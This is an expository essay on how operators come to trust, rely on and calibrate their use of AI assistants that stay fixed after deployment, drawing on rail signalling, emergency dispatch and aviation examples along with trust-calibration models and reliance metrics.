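# Operators' trust in AI assistants that stay fixed after deployment in safety operations

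## Fixed assistants, operators and the meaning of trust

Researchers who study trust in automation examine how people come to depend on machines that do part of their work, and whether they are right to. This question matters most in safety operations, which is work meant to prevent harm or respond to it, such as emergency dispatch, train signalling or plant control. The operator is the person who uses an AI assistant in live work and decides whether to act on its advice. Many such assistants are fixed, meaning that they do not learn during use and change only when the developer releases a new version.

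British train signallers have worked with a fixed assistant, Automatic Route Setting (ARS), since the late 1980s. ARS reads the timetable, sets a route for each train that enters the signaller's area and, when two trains need the same track, works out which should go first. On the signaller's screens, trains that ARS is routing have a blue code and other trains have a pink one. If ARS is about to make an unhelpful move, the signaller can set a route first, switch ARS off over one stretch of line or, rarely, switch it off altogether. Balfe, Sharples and Wilson explain in *Impact of Automation* that a separate system, the interlocking, stops signallers from setting routes that would put a second train into an occupied section of track. A poor choice by ARS therefore usually causes a delay of minutes rather than a fatal accident.

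Modern Railways' *Informed Sources*, a column in the British trade press, calls ARS an early form of artificial intelligence. Engineers drew up its tables of weightings by hand for every workstation and did not train it on data. Like a modern trained model that its developer has frozen, ARS does not change in response to anything that happens during a shift.

Newer assistants are reaching other control rooms. *Survey* (Carey, 2026) reports that 42 per cent of 911 centres are using, piloting or evaluating AI, based on responses from 740 emergency communications professionals in the United States. The respondents thought centres should first use AI for routine tasks such as call transcription, translation and non-emergency calls. The police in Boulder, Colorado, chose to use an AI agent named "Ashley" for non-emergency calls, according to *Colo. Police Department to Use AI Assistant for Non-Emergency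 Calls* (2026).

### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

Most research on automation treats trust as an attitude. Lee and See's 2004 review, *Trust in automation*, defines it as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the outcome is uncertain and the individual is vulnerable. The agent may be a person or a machine. Other scholars had defined trust as a willingness to put oneself at risk, or even as the state of being at risk. Lee and See separated the attitude from the act because what operators do also depends on factors such as their workload, their confidence in their own skill and the time it takes to engage the machine. A definition that combines attitude and act makes it hard to tell which of these factors influenced the operator.

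They therefore distinguish trust from reliance, which is the behaviour of following the assistant or leaving a task to it, however the operator feels about it. A researcher can measure trust with a questionnaire, but has to observe reliance.

Trustworthiness is the assistant's actual fitness for a given task and setting, whatever anyone thinks of it. Lucas, Becerik-Gerber and Roll (2024), in *Calibrating workers’ trust in intelligent automated systems*, stress the gap between what workers believe about a system and what it can do. A single figure seldom captures trustworthiness. A former signaller interviewed for Balfe's *Appropriate automation of rail signalling systems* (2010) said that ARS did what it was supposed to do 85 to 95 per cent of the time. That figure is one person's impression, and it doesn't show where ARS fails. Balfe's interviewees found ARS very good with punctual trains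 on an open railway and poor once trains ran late or track was out of use. One signalling centre keeps ARS permanently off in some areas because so many movements there are short shunts that aren't in the timetable.

Trusting automation more than it deserves can lead to accidents. The automated navigation system of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Lee and See contrast this with paper mills where some operators rejected automated controllers and so lost much of their potential benefit.

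How much operators rely on a system can also differ from how much they trust it, and this is easier to miss because nothing has to go wrong. One signaller told Balfe that he usually switched ARS off during disruption, but had to let it try to run the rest of the area while he focused on the trouble spot. He relied on software he doubted because he had too much to do. Another signaller, who also had doubts about ARS, sometimes switched it off on quiet weekends because, he said, he was bored. An operator may also trust a machine and intend to use it, but not have time to engage it. An observer who counted only how often each person used the automation would misjudge how much all three trusted it. In *Understanding Is Key*, Balfe, Sharples and Wilson (2018) found that overall trust in ARS was neutral across a larger group of signallers, although signallers rarely turn it off completely.

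What the operator trusts also matters. Signallers have great trust in the interlocking, and Balfe suggests that this is why low trust in ARS does little harm, since their doubts concern delay more than collision. Operators may also be trusting the machine's developers. Lucas and colleagues accept that a machine has no intentions, but point out that workers draw conclusions from the intentions they attribute to its developers. Workers tend to assume that the developers designed a system to keep them safe, even where the developers never considered their safety. This assumption has some importance with a fixed assistant, because only the developer can change the model.

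### What "fixed" means

The clearest official statement of the distinction is in the *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, published in 2024 by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator. The roadmap distinguishes "learned" AI, which is trained beforehand and stays static in the operating environment, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing in response to what it encounters in use. Some experts call these off-line and on-line learning, but the FAA avoids those terms because a reader might take "on-line" to mean connected to the internet.

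The FAA needs the distinction between learned and learning systems for safety assurance, the activities and evidence that justify accepting a system's risks. A developer can put a learned system through assurance before anyone flies with it, then monitor it in service like any other aircraft equipment. A learning system keeps changing in service, so nobody can qualify each version, and the assurance has to cover the learning process itself. The FAA regards that as a matter for research.

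An assistant is fixed if its learned parameters, the numbers that training has set, do not change while it is in use. The developer may still record data from service, train the system further and deploy the new version, provided that this version also goes through assurance.

### What can still change around a fixed model

Operators may still find that a fixed assistant behaves differently from one day or moment to the next, often because its inputs have changed. ARS repeats its calculations every ten seconds, so a signaller who asks what it plans to do with a train may get an answer that is true at that moment but wrong by the time the software sets the route. Over months, the timetable matters more. One missing code can stop ARS from recognising a train, and signallers told Balfe that a new timetable tended to bring a batch of such errors, which the planning department corrected over time.

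The work can also change after the tool is installed. Traffic through a junction shifts over the years while the weightings stay the same. The railway introduced a new performance measure that penalises a train for reaching any destination five or more minutes late. ARS predates the measure and takes no account of it. The software was no worse, but it had become less fit for the job, so a signaller who still trusted it as much as in the year it was installed would have trusted it too much. The FAA similarly recognises that learned AI may perform worse if conditions fall outside the range the developer considered.

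Settings are another source of change. The trade magazine Rail Engineer describes a British investigation of a level crossing near Witham station. Drivers had complained that signals cleared late on the approach to the station, so staff used a "non-stopping" setting for trains that were due to stop there. This kept the crossing closed for longer. The signallers did not know how this affected the crossing's warning time.

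Many recent assistants also draw on stored material, such as retrieved procedures or notes from earlier sessions. Replacing a dispatch protocol in the document store changes the assistant's answers without changing the model. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Centered Human-AI Collaboration (HCHAC)*, put language-model agents with memory one level below those that also learn autonomously. These levels are harder to separate in practice. When an assistant writes its own notes and reads them on the next shift, its parameters stay fixed, but the system as a whole retains something from its experience that tests of the model alone would not cover.

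Finally, the version may differ between users on the same day. ATSB, Australia's transport safety investigator, published a confidential report titled *Automatic Train Protection (ATP) failures on [Operator] locomotives*. A maintenance firm blamed the failures on an old software version, since other companies ran newer versions without the fault. The train company thought the track network was to blame. Drivers were left with safety equipment that failed at a known place, and according to the report, nobody was willing to take responsibility for it.

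### Why a frozen language model can give different answers

The FAA describes learned AI as "fixed and deterministic". An assistant built on a language model can be fixed without being deterministic. The model uses its parameters to score every possible next word or word fragment based on the text so far, and a formula turns the scores into probabilities. The program running the model then usually picks one at random, in proportion to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

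Suppose a dispatcher asks whether a call needs a higher priority, and the answer depends on one word, with the model giving "yes" a probability of 0.7 and "no" a probability of 0.3. Frozen parameters keep those probabilities the same for the same text, but the answer can still vary. If the dispatcher asks ten times, about three of the replies will be "no".

Developers can narrow this spread with a setting called temperature. The formula divides each score by the temperature T, which has the same effect as raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling so that they add up to one. At T = 0.5, the 0.7 and 0.3 become 0.49 and 0.09, or about 84 and 16 per cent after rescaling. As T approaches zero, the program always picks the most likely word. Even then, if two words are almost equally likely, tiny rounding differences may change which one it picks. These differences can depend on how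 the computer groups requests from many users.

In practice, the input text itself often differs. It includes the developer's standing instructions, the earlier conversation and any documents the program has retrieved, so two dispatchers who type the same question may submit quite different inputs. This means an operator can learn less from any one trial. A bad move by ARS at a junction is good evidence of what will happen there next time in the same conditions, whereas one good answer from a language model shows that it can produce that answer but is much weaker evidence of how often it will.

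### From an operator's report to a new version

Only the developer can change the model in response to what operators learn by using it. In outline, the operator notices a wrong result and reports it. The developer's staff review the report and try to work out whether the error came from the model, the data it received or the way the operator used it. If the model caused the error, they gather similar cases and retrain it or, in software like ARS, they change the weightings by hand. They then test and release the new version, and the operators have to find out what has changed.

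A report can stall at any of these points. Balfe found no formal channel from the signalling centres to the planners who enter the timetable data, so errors went uncorrected until they caused a delay and somebody traced it to its source. Such a system misses many errors, because there is no delay to trace when a signaller catches a bad move in time. Faults in the weightings were hard to correct because any change was expensive and needed extensive testing, and only a safety concern would make the business case for an immediate change. Staff logged the other faults for a periodic upgrade, though the designers might not find a fix. The FAA accepts a similar limit for learned AI, since the need for assurance restricts how often a developer can issue updates.

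Safety concerns can also take years to resolve. In October 2017 the signalling system on the Cambrian line in Wales restarted and then failed to send trains the temporary speed restrictions in force. The rail regulator, ORR (2024), records that the supplier, Hitachi STS, added memory that keeps these restrictions through a restart, and that Network Rail, which runs Britain's rail infrastructure, has used the changed system since May 2022, about four and a half years after the incident. Engineers can trace a fault in conventional software like this to a particular component, but they can seldom do so with a trained model.

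Operators notice when their reports seem to have no effect. In *Safety Related Incidents and Signaller Workload Increase Caused by Automatic Route Setting*, Cash (2020), the general secretary of the rail union RMT, demanded to know why Network Rail was still carrying known ARS faults into new signalling. This is one side's account of a dispute. A signaller in Balfe's material said that the developers had fixed many problems over the years, but that others had gone "back and back and back".

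Operators learn from every encounter, but the assistant learns from none until the next version. One signaller had seen ARS run early empty trains into a station and hold up punctual ones behind them. He now watches for this constantly, and ARS will do it again whenever the same conditions recur. Between releases, then, nearly all improvement in how the two work together has to come from the operator. Operators can learn to anticipate a fault that repeats, but Balfe found no standard ARS training that would pass this knowledge on to others. A new version may also make some of it wrong.

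Researchers and regulators disagree about how to handle such a partnership. Some aim for calibration, a match between the operator's trust and what the assistant can do. There is also disagreement about what the operator is being asked to trust. Gao and colleagues describe AI agents as teammates under human leadership, whereas the FAA wants pilots to treat AI only as a system and avoids speaking of trust in it. More sceptical writers doubt that operators can be the main safeguard, however good the tool or the training. There is evidence on each of the four questions that divide these views: whether operators can learn where a fixed assistant fails; whether they rely on assistants too much or too little; whether confidence scores, explanations and warnings improve that reliance; and whether feedback to developers, and the resulting new versions, repair or disturb trust.

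## The view that trust should match the tool's reliability

Supporters of calibration hold that an operator should trust an assistant as much as its performance warrants. Kraus and colleagues (2019), in *The more you know*, credit the idea to a 1987 work by Bonnie Muir. Lee and See later turned it into advice for developers: "Design for appropriate trust not greater trust." On this view, too much trust and too little are both failures, and a developer who only tries to increase operators' trust may replace too little with too much.

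### Misuse and disuse

Parasuraman and Riley (1997) gave the two failures their usual names, misuse and disuse. Misuse is relying too much on automation, which can lead people to monitor it badly or make biased decisions. Disuse is neglecting or underusing it. They also described "abuse", in which designers and managers automate a function without due regard for the people who will work with it. Abuse can promote both misuse and disuse, so Parasuraman and Riley did not blame operators alone. They found that false alarms commonly cause disuse, often because designers set the trade-off between false alarms and missed dangers without considering how rare the danger is.

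Lee and See cite an Airbus A320 whose pilots trusted the autopilot and did not take over even as it crashed the aircraft. The paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers made the opposite mistake. A general warning against automation might have helped the pilots but would have made things worse at the mills, and a campaign to build trust would have had the reverse effects. Much of the view's appeal is that its advice to match trust to capability suits both cases.

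Lee and See also explain that trust matters more when a machine is too complex for the operator to understand fully and the situation requires an action that no procedure covers. Trust matters less in stable work because people can follow established procedures.

On this view, trust should do more than match the tool's capability on average. It should also have resolution, which means it changes enough when capability changes. An operator who rates their trust at six out of ten for a poor tool and seven for an excellent one has low resolution. Trust should also have specificity, which means it follows the capability of a particular function at a particular time. A signaller shows specificity by leaving punctual trains to ARS but watching it closely during disruption, rather than feeling equally confident about it all day.

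A trusting character may not by itself make people miss a machine's failures. In an experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman that Lee and See report, people who scored high on a complacency questionnaire detected 53.4 per cent of automation failures when the machine's reliability stayed constant, while low scorers detected 18.7 per cent. Lee and See suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to what a machine can do, but they offer this only as an idea for further research.

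### How trust forms

Operators trust or distrust a tool to some degree before they use it. *Trust in automated vehicles* (Walker, Forster and colleagues, 2023) discusses a widely used model with three layers of trust. Dispositional trust is a person's general tendency to trust automation, and it varies with age, culture and personality. Situational trust is what someone shows at one moment in particular conditions, such as bad weather or a difficult manoeuvre. Learned trust builds up through experience with the system. Walker and colleagues think that researchers often confuse situational with learned trust, so they propose a different account. The user starts with expectations, based on disposition and on what other people and the media have said, and then calibrates them by using the system in one situation after another.

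In a road study by Beggiato and colleagues, fifteen drivers who had never used adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a safe distance from the one in front, read the manual and then drove the same route ten times over two months. Their trust rose steeply after the first drive and levelled off after the fifth. However, drivers tend to forget limitations they never meet on the road, so steady trust may mean only that nothing new has happened. Walker and colleagues conclude that researchers should measure experience by the number of distinct situations encountered, not by hours or kilometres. By that measure, a signaller who has watched ARS route a thousand punctual trains has very little experience of it.

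Muir proposed that trust in machines grows in the same stages as trust between people. The operator first learns to predict what the machine will do (predictability), then comes to count on it to behave consistently (dependability), and finally develops a more general confidence in it (faith). When Muir and Neville Moray tested this in 1996 on a simulated milk pasteurisation plant, they found the opposite order, with faith important at the start and predictability last. Lee and See attribute this to participants having read a description of the automation's purpose before they had much chance to see it perform. They replace the stages with three kinds of information: performance (what the machine does), process (how it works) and purpose (why its designers built it). Trust can start from whichever the operator has first. A newcomer to a control room may well hear what a tool is for before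 seeing it work, and would then base early trust largely on what other people have said about it.

Jieun Lee (2020), in *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control*, repeated the pasteurising experiment on a reprogrammed simulated plant, first with 12 male students and later with engineering students, and ran a separate experiment in a driving simulator. In general, dependability predicted trust best throughout, which fits neither Muir's order nor its reverse. FORRT's entry on *Trust in automation. Part II*, in an online atlas of repeated experiments, lists a 2021 article on the pasteurising work as a failed replication. Students running a simulated dairy differ greatly from experienced operators, but these results leave little support for any fixed sequence. They fit better with Lee and See's looser claim that trust develops according to the information available.

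According to Lucas and colleagues, people who have not yet seen a machine work commonly assume that it is perfect. After the machine makes an error, they may regain some trust if it then performs well, but not their original blind faith. This pattern is not universal. The cruise-control drivers, for example, began with less trust and gained it through use.

Whether operators use automation depends on their self-confidence as well as their trust in it. In *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, John D. Lee (1992) had people run a simulated pasteurising plant with three controllers that they could leave on automatic or work by hand. Participants rated their trust in the automatic controllers and their confidence in their own manual control. A statistical model that combined these ratings with each person's bias accounted for between 60.9 and 86.5 per cent of the variation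 in how much people used the automatic controllers. Those figures include variation explained by the biases, so they don't measure how much trust explains by itself. People tend to work by hand when they have high confidence in themselves and low trust in the machine, and to use the machine when the reverse is true.

Self-confidence can be as badly calibrated as trust. Lee and See describe an experiment in which people had more confidence in themselves than in automation that was based on their behaviour and performed exactly as well. In a study of a car navigation aid, the aid's errors reduced drivers' trust and reliance more in a familiar city than in an unfamiliar one. An experienced dispatcher could therefore judge a tool correctly and still use it too little because they overestimate their own ability.

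### When advice is worth accepting

The calibration view implies a rule for individual decisions. Suppose that following correct advice gains b, following wrong advice costs c, and working unaided is worth 0. If the advice has a probability p of being right, an operator who accepts it can expect to gain pb − (1 − p)c. This is more than 0 when pb is greater than (1 − p)c, which rearranges to:

p > c/(b + c)

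Suppose a routing suggestion saves one minute when it is right and adds four minutes of delay when it is wrong. Accepting such suggestions saves time on average only if the tool is right more than 4/(1 + 4), or 80 per cent, of the time. A tool that is right 90 per cent of the time saves an average of 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5 minutes per suggestion, while one that is right 70 per cent of the time loses 0.5 minutes. If the advice instead concerns the priority of an emergency call, and a wrong answer does 19 times as much harm as a right one does good, the threshold rises to 95 per cent, and the operator should no longer accept advice that is right 90 per cent of the time. Operators therefore need to know how much harm an error would do as well as how often the tool makes one.

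Working unaided is rarely worth exactly 0, because operators make mistakes too. If an operator working alone would be right with probability q, and the gains and losses are the same whoever decides, b and c cancel out and the rule is to accept when p is greater than q. An operator can therefore judge the tool accurately and still wrongly reject it out of misplaced self-confidence. For example, a dispatcher who is right 85 per cent of the time but believes the figure is 95 will reject a tool that is right 90 per cent of the time.

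The rule uses the probability for the case at hand, which is why Lee and See insist on specificity. Suppose, using invented figures, that ARS makes good moves 97 per cent of the time when trains are punctual and 60 per cent of the time during disruption, and that 15 per cent of its moves come during disruption. Its overall record would be about 91 per cent. With the threshold at 0.8, a signaller who trusted it at 0.91 in all conditions would be calibrated on average but would let every move through, including those made during disruption, which would lose an average of one minute each.

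The same arithmetic supports Lee and See's suggestion that a simpler, less capable machine may sometimes serve operators better than a complex one they cannot understand. A complex tool might be right in 92 cases out of 100 but err unpredictably. If a right answer gains the operator one minute and a wrong one loses four, accepting every answer gains 92 − 32 = 60 minutes. A simpler tool might be right in only 88 cases, but with all 12 of its errors falling within 15 cases that the operator can recognise. By working unaided in those 15 and accepting the tool's answers in the other 85, the operator gains 85 minutes. This advantage depends on the operator learning to recognise those 15 cases.

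Lee and See treat calculations of this kind as a standard for how much trust is warranted, not as a description of what people do. Experienced decision makers seldom consciously compare all the options. They also rely on rules, reputation and their feelings about the machine, and Lee and See think those feelings have the greatest influence.

### How trust changes while the tool stays the same

Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, offer a formula for how trust responds to experience. They represent a person's trust as a Beta distribution, a probability distribution over values from 0 to 1 whose shape depends on two numbers, α and β. The predicted level of trust is its mean:

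trust = α/(α + β)

Each success the person sees adds a weight wˢ to α, and each failure adds a weight wᶠ to β. The starting values of α and β reflect the person's attitude before any experience with the machine.

Suppose α and β both start at 2, each success adds 1 to α, and each failure adds 3 to β. Trust, which is α/(α + β), then starts at 0.5. After 20 successes, α is 22 and β is still 2, so trust is 22/24, or 0.92. One failure raises β to 5 and cuts trust to 22/27, or 0.81. Trust takes 33 more successes to return to 0.92, because 55/60 equals 22/24. If successes and failures both had a weight of 1, recovery would take 11. The tool's reliability could have stayed the same throughout, since even a fixed tool that is right 95 per cent of the time will err about once in 20 cases.

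A failure's effect on trust also depends on when it happens. With these weights, a failure on the first case would have cut trust from 0.5 to 0.29, whereas after 200 successes it would cut trust from 0.99 to 0.98. So a new operator and a veteran can draw very different conclusions from the same error.

Guo and Yang tested their model on data from 39 people, with an average age of 24, who steered four simulated drones while looking for threats in the drones' images. An automatic detector that was 70, 80 or 90 per cent reliable alerted them to threats. The participants reported their trust after each of 100 trials. Given the first ten reports and then one in every ten, the model predicted trust with a typical error of 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.101 and 0.139 for two earlier models. For most participants, a failure affected trust more than a success did. The model did not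 work well for some people whose trust swung up and down unpredictably, or for four participants who almost always reported very low trust.

The model also implies that trust will level off if the machine's reliability, r, stays constant. The level it approaches is:

rwˢ/(rwˢ + (1 − r)wᶠ)

With equal weights this equals r, so long experience produces calibrated trust. With the illustrative weights of 1 and 3, trust in a tool that is right 90 per cent of the time settles at 0.75. If trust were a belief about how often the tool is right, such an operator would keep underestimating the tool however long they used it, and would reject its advice wherever the threshold was 0.8. Giving failures extra weight because their consequences are serious would count those consequences twice, since the threshold already includes them. However, a questionnaire rating of 0.75 may not mean that the person expects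 the tool to be right 75 per cent of the time, so the formula cannot show that experienced operators under-trust their tools.

Under-trust can also reinforce itself. Continuing the example, a second failure straight after the first would lower trust to 22/30, or 0.73. Ten further successes would bring it back to 0.8, but an operator who has switched the tool off may never see them. Lee and See explain that people usually have to rely on a machine for their trust in it to grow, though this depends on the type of machine. Someone can ignore a tool that highlights possible targets and still see how well it does, but they can see how well automation carries out actions, such as controlling a pump, only while it is running. On this reasoning, a signaller who turns ARS off learns nothing about the routes it would have set, while a dispatcher can go on comparing an assistant's suggestions with what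 happens.

Guo and Yang assume that the machine's ability is constant, which suits a fixed assistant better than one that learns. They also assume that each result is clearly a success or a failure and that the person sees it immediately. In safety operations, the outcome of a decision may not be known for hours, or ever. The formula also does not distinguish between kinds of failure. Lee and See report that a small fault with unpredictable results damages trust more than a large but constant one, and that trust can grow despite a systematic fault once operators find a way to handle it.

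### Measuring calibration

To measure calibration, researchers need to know both how well the tool performs and how much people trust it. In some surveys, users instead judge for themselves whether the two match. Rehman (2026), in *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems*, surveyed 342 AI users in South Korea, each of whom rated a system of their own choice. The calibration questions asked whether their trust matched the system's performance and whether they could judge when to trust it. People who rated their own calibration higher also reported relying more on the system.

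Rehman acknowledges that people's ratings of how well their trust is calibrated may be wrong, and that only independent evidence of the system's performance can show whether they are. In the survey, people who trusted their system more also tended to rate their trust as better calibrated. This is a further reason for caution, because someone who trusts a tool too much could easily do the same, being sure that the tool is right and so deserves the trust.

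Walker and colleagues argue instead that people's own assessment of the balance between trust and capability gives more insight into how, why and when they use automation than an objective measure of that balance. In their example, a driver who gets ready to take the wheel because they expect a takeover request may have well-calibrated trust, whatever the car's overall performance. This argument is fair when the aim is to explain behaviour, since people act on their own estimate of a machine and not on accuracy figures they have never seen. It works less well when the aim is safety, because whether the driver was right to expect a request still depends on the car. Similarly, a manager who wants to know whether operators will catch a wrong answer needs a record of when the tool was wrong.

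A more direct method is to count how often people follow right advice and how often they follow wrong advice. An operator who accepts 95 per cent of the right advice and 90 per cent of the wrong advice is barely telling them apart, and reducing that operator's trust might simply lower both rates. In *The Importance of Distrust in AI*, Peters and Visser (2023) argue that to avoid over-relying on a system, people need to be able to identify reasons not to rely on it, and that merely being unwilling to rely on it does not give them this ability. They suggest that trust and healthy distrust are separate attitudes that a user can hold at the same time. Their argument is based mainly on research into trust between people and trust in automation.

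Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, argue that counting right and wrong advice mixes up two problems, since operators may follow the tool too often or too seldom overall, or may follow it in the wrong cases. To separate these, the researchers define the reliance level as the share of disagreements with the AI in which a person goes with its answer. They then compare the person's results with those of an ideal decision maker who sees the same information and always picks the answer with the better expected payoff.

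In an invented example, a dispatcher and an assistant disagree about the priority of 100 calls, and one of them is right on each call. The assistant is right on 54 of the 60 calls with a clear line, but on only 10 of the 40 with a noisy line. The table shows the average result of different ways of settling the disagreements, assuming the dispatcher can tell whether the line is clear but has no other clue about who is right.

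| What the dispatcher does | Reliance level | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Never follows the assistant | 0% | 36 |
| Always follows it | 100% | 64 |
| Follows it on all clear calls and half the noisy ones | 80% | 74 |
| Follows it on 40 clear calls and 20 noisy ones | 60% | 58 |
| Follows it on all clear calls and no noisy ones | 60% | 84 |

The best that anyone can do is 84, which is 20 more than always following the assistant. Guo and colleagues divide each dispatcher's loss by this difference. The dispatcher who gets 74 right chooses the best cases first but follows the assistant too often, and so has a "reliance loss" of 10/20, or 0.5. The one who gets 58 right follows the assistant as often as is ideal, but still does worse than someone who always follows it. All of that loss comes from choosing the wrong calls, which Guo and colleagues call "discrimination loss", and here it is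 26/20, or 1.3. Telling dispatchers how often the assistant is right might help someone who follows it too often, but would do little for someone who follows it on the wrong calls.

Simple counting would also count 16 errors against the ideal dispatcher, who accepts wrong advice on 6 clear calls and rejects right advice on 10 noisy ones, even though nobody could have avoided those errors with the information available at the time. When Guo and colleagues applied their method to three well-known experiments, they found specific sources of loss that the original interpretations had not considered. Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller (2023) surveyed attempts to improve calibration and likewise found that the way researchers measured calibration often limited what they could conclude about whether an attempt had worked.

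Guo and colleagues' method requires knowing what the person would have decided without the tool and what the right answer was. An experimenter can ask participants to decide once alone and again with advice, but a control room can seldom do this. A signaller watching ARS does not make a separate decision about every train, and when a signaller steps in to stop a bad move, nobody finds out for certain what the consequences would have been.

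## Whether the assistant is a tool or a teammate

Calibration concerns how well an assistant performs, but people usually also expect a colleague to speak up when something looks wrong and to answer for mistakes afterwards. Aviation regulators disagree about whether any of these expectations should apply to AI. The FAA wants pilots to treat AI as equipment, while the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has called one category of AI "human-AI teaming".

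### The FAA's case for a tool

The FAA's 2024 roadmap includes the principle "Avoid Personification", under which AI can perform autopilot functions but cannot be a copilot. It also cannot be part of crew resource management, in which crew members divide work, raise concerns and check one another, although it can affect what the crew has to do.

The FAA's concern is partly about responsibility. In its view, when automation takes over people's work, responsibility shifts from the operator to the system's designer. The designer must specify which duties remain with people and which requirements the system must meet, and is responsible for whether it meets them. An AI system may control some functions of a flight, but the FAA says it "is not accountable for anything". Its designer and maintainer are accountable, unless the law places responsibility elsewhere.

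Suppose an assistant gives a cardiac arrest a low priority and the dispatcher accepts it. If control room staff see the assistant as a colleague who made a mistake, an inquiry may look only at how the assistant and dispatcher worked together that night. If they see it as equipment, someone is more likely to ask why the developer released a version that makes this error.

The FAA is also concerned that a human-like image misleads pilots about how the system fails. Pilots need a solid understanding of how automation works and malfunctions, and software malfunctions differently from a person. A tired copilot may slow down or sound unsure, which other pilots learn to notice, but software can give a wrong answer as quickly and fluently as a right one. The missing timetable code that stops ARS from recognising a train would be unlikely to confuse a signaller looking at the same screen.

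The FAA also warns that an AI system is not another human with whom pilots can "reason or negotiate". This is obvious with ARS, which signallers can only pre-empt or switch off. It is less obvious with an assistant built on a language model, because a dispatcher who objects to an answer may well get a different one. But the model produces its next answer from text that now includes the objection, so the new answer may reflect the dispatcher's insistence rather than any new fact about the call.

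The FAA bases this argument on aviation's long experience with complex automation. It wants the industry to keep handling problems between people and automation as it always has, unless AI adds new risks. One of its examples of AI already in aviation is ACAS X, a newer standard for aircraft collision-avoidance equipment. ACAS X uses risk models produced by machine learning and replaced an older design based on scenarios.

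But the same FAA roadmap acknowledges that people often cannot make sense of the numbers inside a neural network, and that engineers may be unable to identify how a learned system could misbehave. In that case, pilots cannot fully understand its malfunctions either. Calling the system a tool may remove a false picture of how it fails without giving pilots an accurate one.

### Whether people can trust a machine at all

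Some philosophers think that trusting a machine is a mistake in principle. *Should Users Trust Advanced AI Assistants?* (Manzini, Keeling and colleagues, 2024) sets out this argument and several replies. When people rely on something, they predict what it will do from its past performance, without considering its motives. When they trust someone, they also believe that the person ought to do what they expect, perhaps out of goodwill or because of a commitment, so broken trust can feel like betrayal. AI systems have no motives and cannot make commitments, so on this view people can rely on them, but to speak of trusting them is a "category error".

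The disagreement is partly about what "trust" means. In Lee and See's sense, a person can trust a pump controller, while the philosophers reserve the word for something more demanding. Agreeing on a definition would not settle the practical question of whether an operator is entitled to expect anything beyond what past performance suggests, and from whom.

One reply is that trust in a machine can come from trust in the people who designed, built or tested it. These people have motives and can make commitments, so the objection does not apply to them. This reply suits a fixed assistant well because its developer decides what goes into each version.

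Other scholars point out that people often feel that they trust a machine, even when they know it has no mind. Manzini and colleagues cite evidence that people build relationships with human-like machines similar to those they have with other people, and that human-like behaviour may even compensate for low reliability. Ruling out such trust by definition could lead researchers to overlook the harm it exposes people to. That is a good reason to study the trust, but it doesn't show that the trust is appropriate, and a critic could say that people simply make the category error often. The evidence also supports the FAA's concern, because human-like behaviour that compensates for low reliability increases trust without increasing capability.

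Manzini and colleagues also argue that mere reliance assumes regular, predictable behaviour, which is often hard to find in AI systems. They accept that it may be a category error to trust an AI because of its supposed motives, but think the concept of trust can still apply because people are uncertain what the system will do. This is less convincing, because people can be uncertain about something without trust being involved. A farmer may be unsure whether it will rain, but does not trust the clouds. The argument is also weaker for ARS, whose faults recur in the same conditions, than for a language model that can answer the same question in two ways.

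Some philosophers distinguish confidence from both trust and reliance. A patient who has never met a hospital's doctors may still be confident of good care because of professional standards, certificates and the law. These philosophers recommend depending on such guarantees instead of on trust when people cannot judge someone's motives or when interests may conflict. The FAA similarly avoids talk of trusting AI and asks the designer for evidence that the system is safe. Much of signallers' trust in the interlocking may be confidence in the engineering and rules behind it.

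### Trust in the assistant and in its developer

Manzini and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind and Google Research, propose that users' trust has two targets, the assistant and its developer. Trust in either can rest on two grounds. One is competence, the ability to do what users expect. The other is alignment, which here means that the assistant or developer acts in keeping with users' interests and values. For an assistant that suggests priorities for emergency calls, this leads to four questions:

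| | Competence | Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| **Assistant** | Does it usually suggest the right priority? | Do its suggestions put the callers in most danger first, or do they favour something else, such as shorter calls? |
| **Developer** | Can its staff find the cause of an error and correct it? | Will they correct an error that harms callers but costs the company nothing? |

An AI assistant can be competent without being aligned with its users' interests. In one of Manzini and colleagues' examples, a user trusts an assistant like a friend to book holidays that suit them, but its developer has designed it to favour airlines and hotels that pay for access. Every booking might be accurate, so checking for errors would not reveal the problem. In another example, a medical assistant trained on forum posts by non-experts gives convincing but unsafe advice. Its developer may have had good intentions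 and still built an assistant that works against its users' interests.

They also think the literature often neglects one kind of over-trust, the wrong assumption that developers are competent enough to build what users need. They consider this especially important in safety-critical settings and want developers there to work with experts in the field. After an update, users who know an older version may make the opposite mistake and underestimate what the new one can do, including any harm it could cause.

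The paper is a philosophical argument rather than an experiment, and it is mainly about personal assistants that act for one user across many parts of life. In a control room, by contrast, the operator rarely chooses or pays for the tool. A developer might serve the employer's interest in handling calls quickly, while the dispatcher worries more about missing an emergency. Aligning the assistant with "the user" is then too simple a goal, because the buyer, the operator and the caller may want different things. Manzini and colleagues acknowledge a similar complication on the developer's side, since one company may build a model and another turn it into a product. An operator may not know which of them could fix a fault.

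The distinction between assistant and developer matters most when something goes wrong. A human colleague who makes a mistake can hear the complaint and do better the next day, but only the developer can correct a fixed assistant. An operator who reports a wrong answer therefore learns about the assistant's competence from the answer and about the developer from what happens to the report. The outcome reflects both the developer's competence and its alignment, because a fault may remain when staff cannot find a solution or when nobody thinks it worth correcting.

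The RMT union's complaint that Network Rail was carrying known ARS faults into new signalling was mostly about the organisation's willingness to act, though it also concerned the quality of the software. A signaller could share that view and still judge accurately what ARS can do at a particular junction. If a questionnaire asked only "How much do you trust ARS?", a low score might reflect doubts about either the software or the organisation. A signaller who doubts the software can watch it more closely, but doubts about the organisation call for a different response, such as going to a manager, the union or the regulator.

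A conversational assistant can obscure this difference. If a dispatcher points out a misread address, the assistant may apologize and use the right address for the rest of the conversation, because the correction is now part of its input. Unless the system stores the correction, the assistant will be just as likely to make the same kind of mistake on the next shift. Although the apology sounds like a commitment to improve, only the developer can make and keep that commitment.

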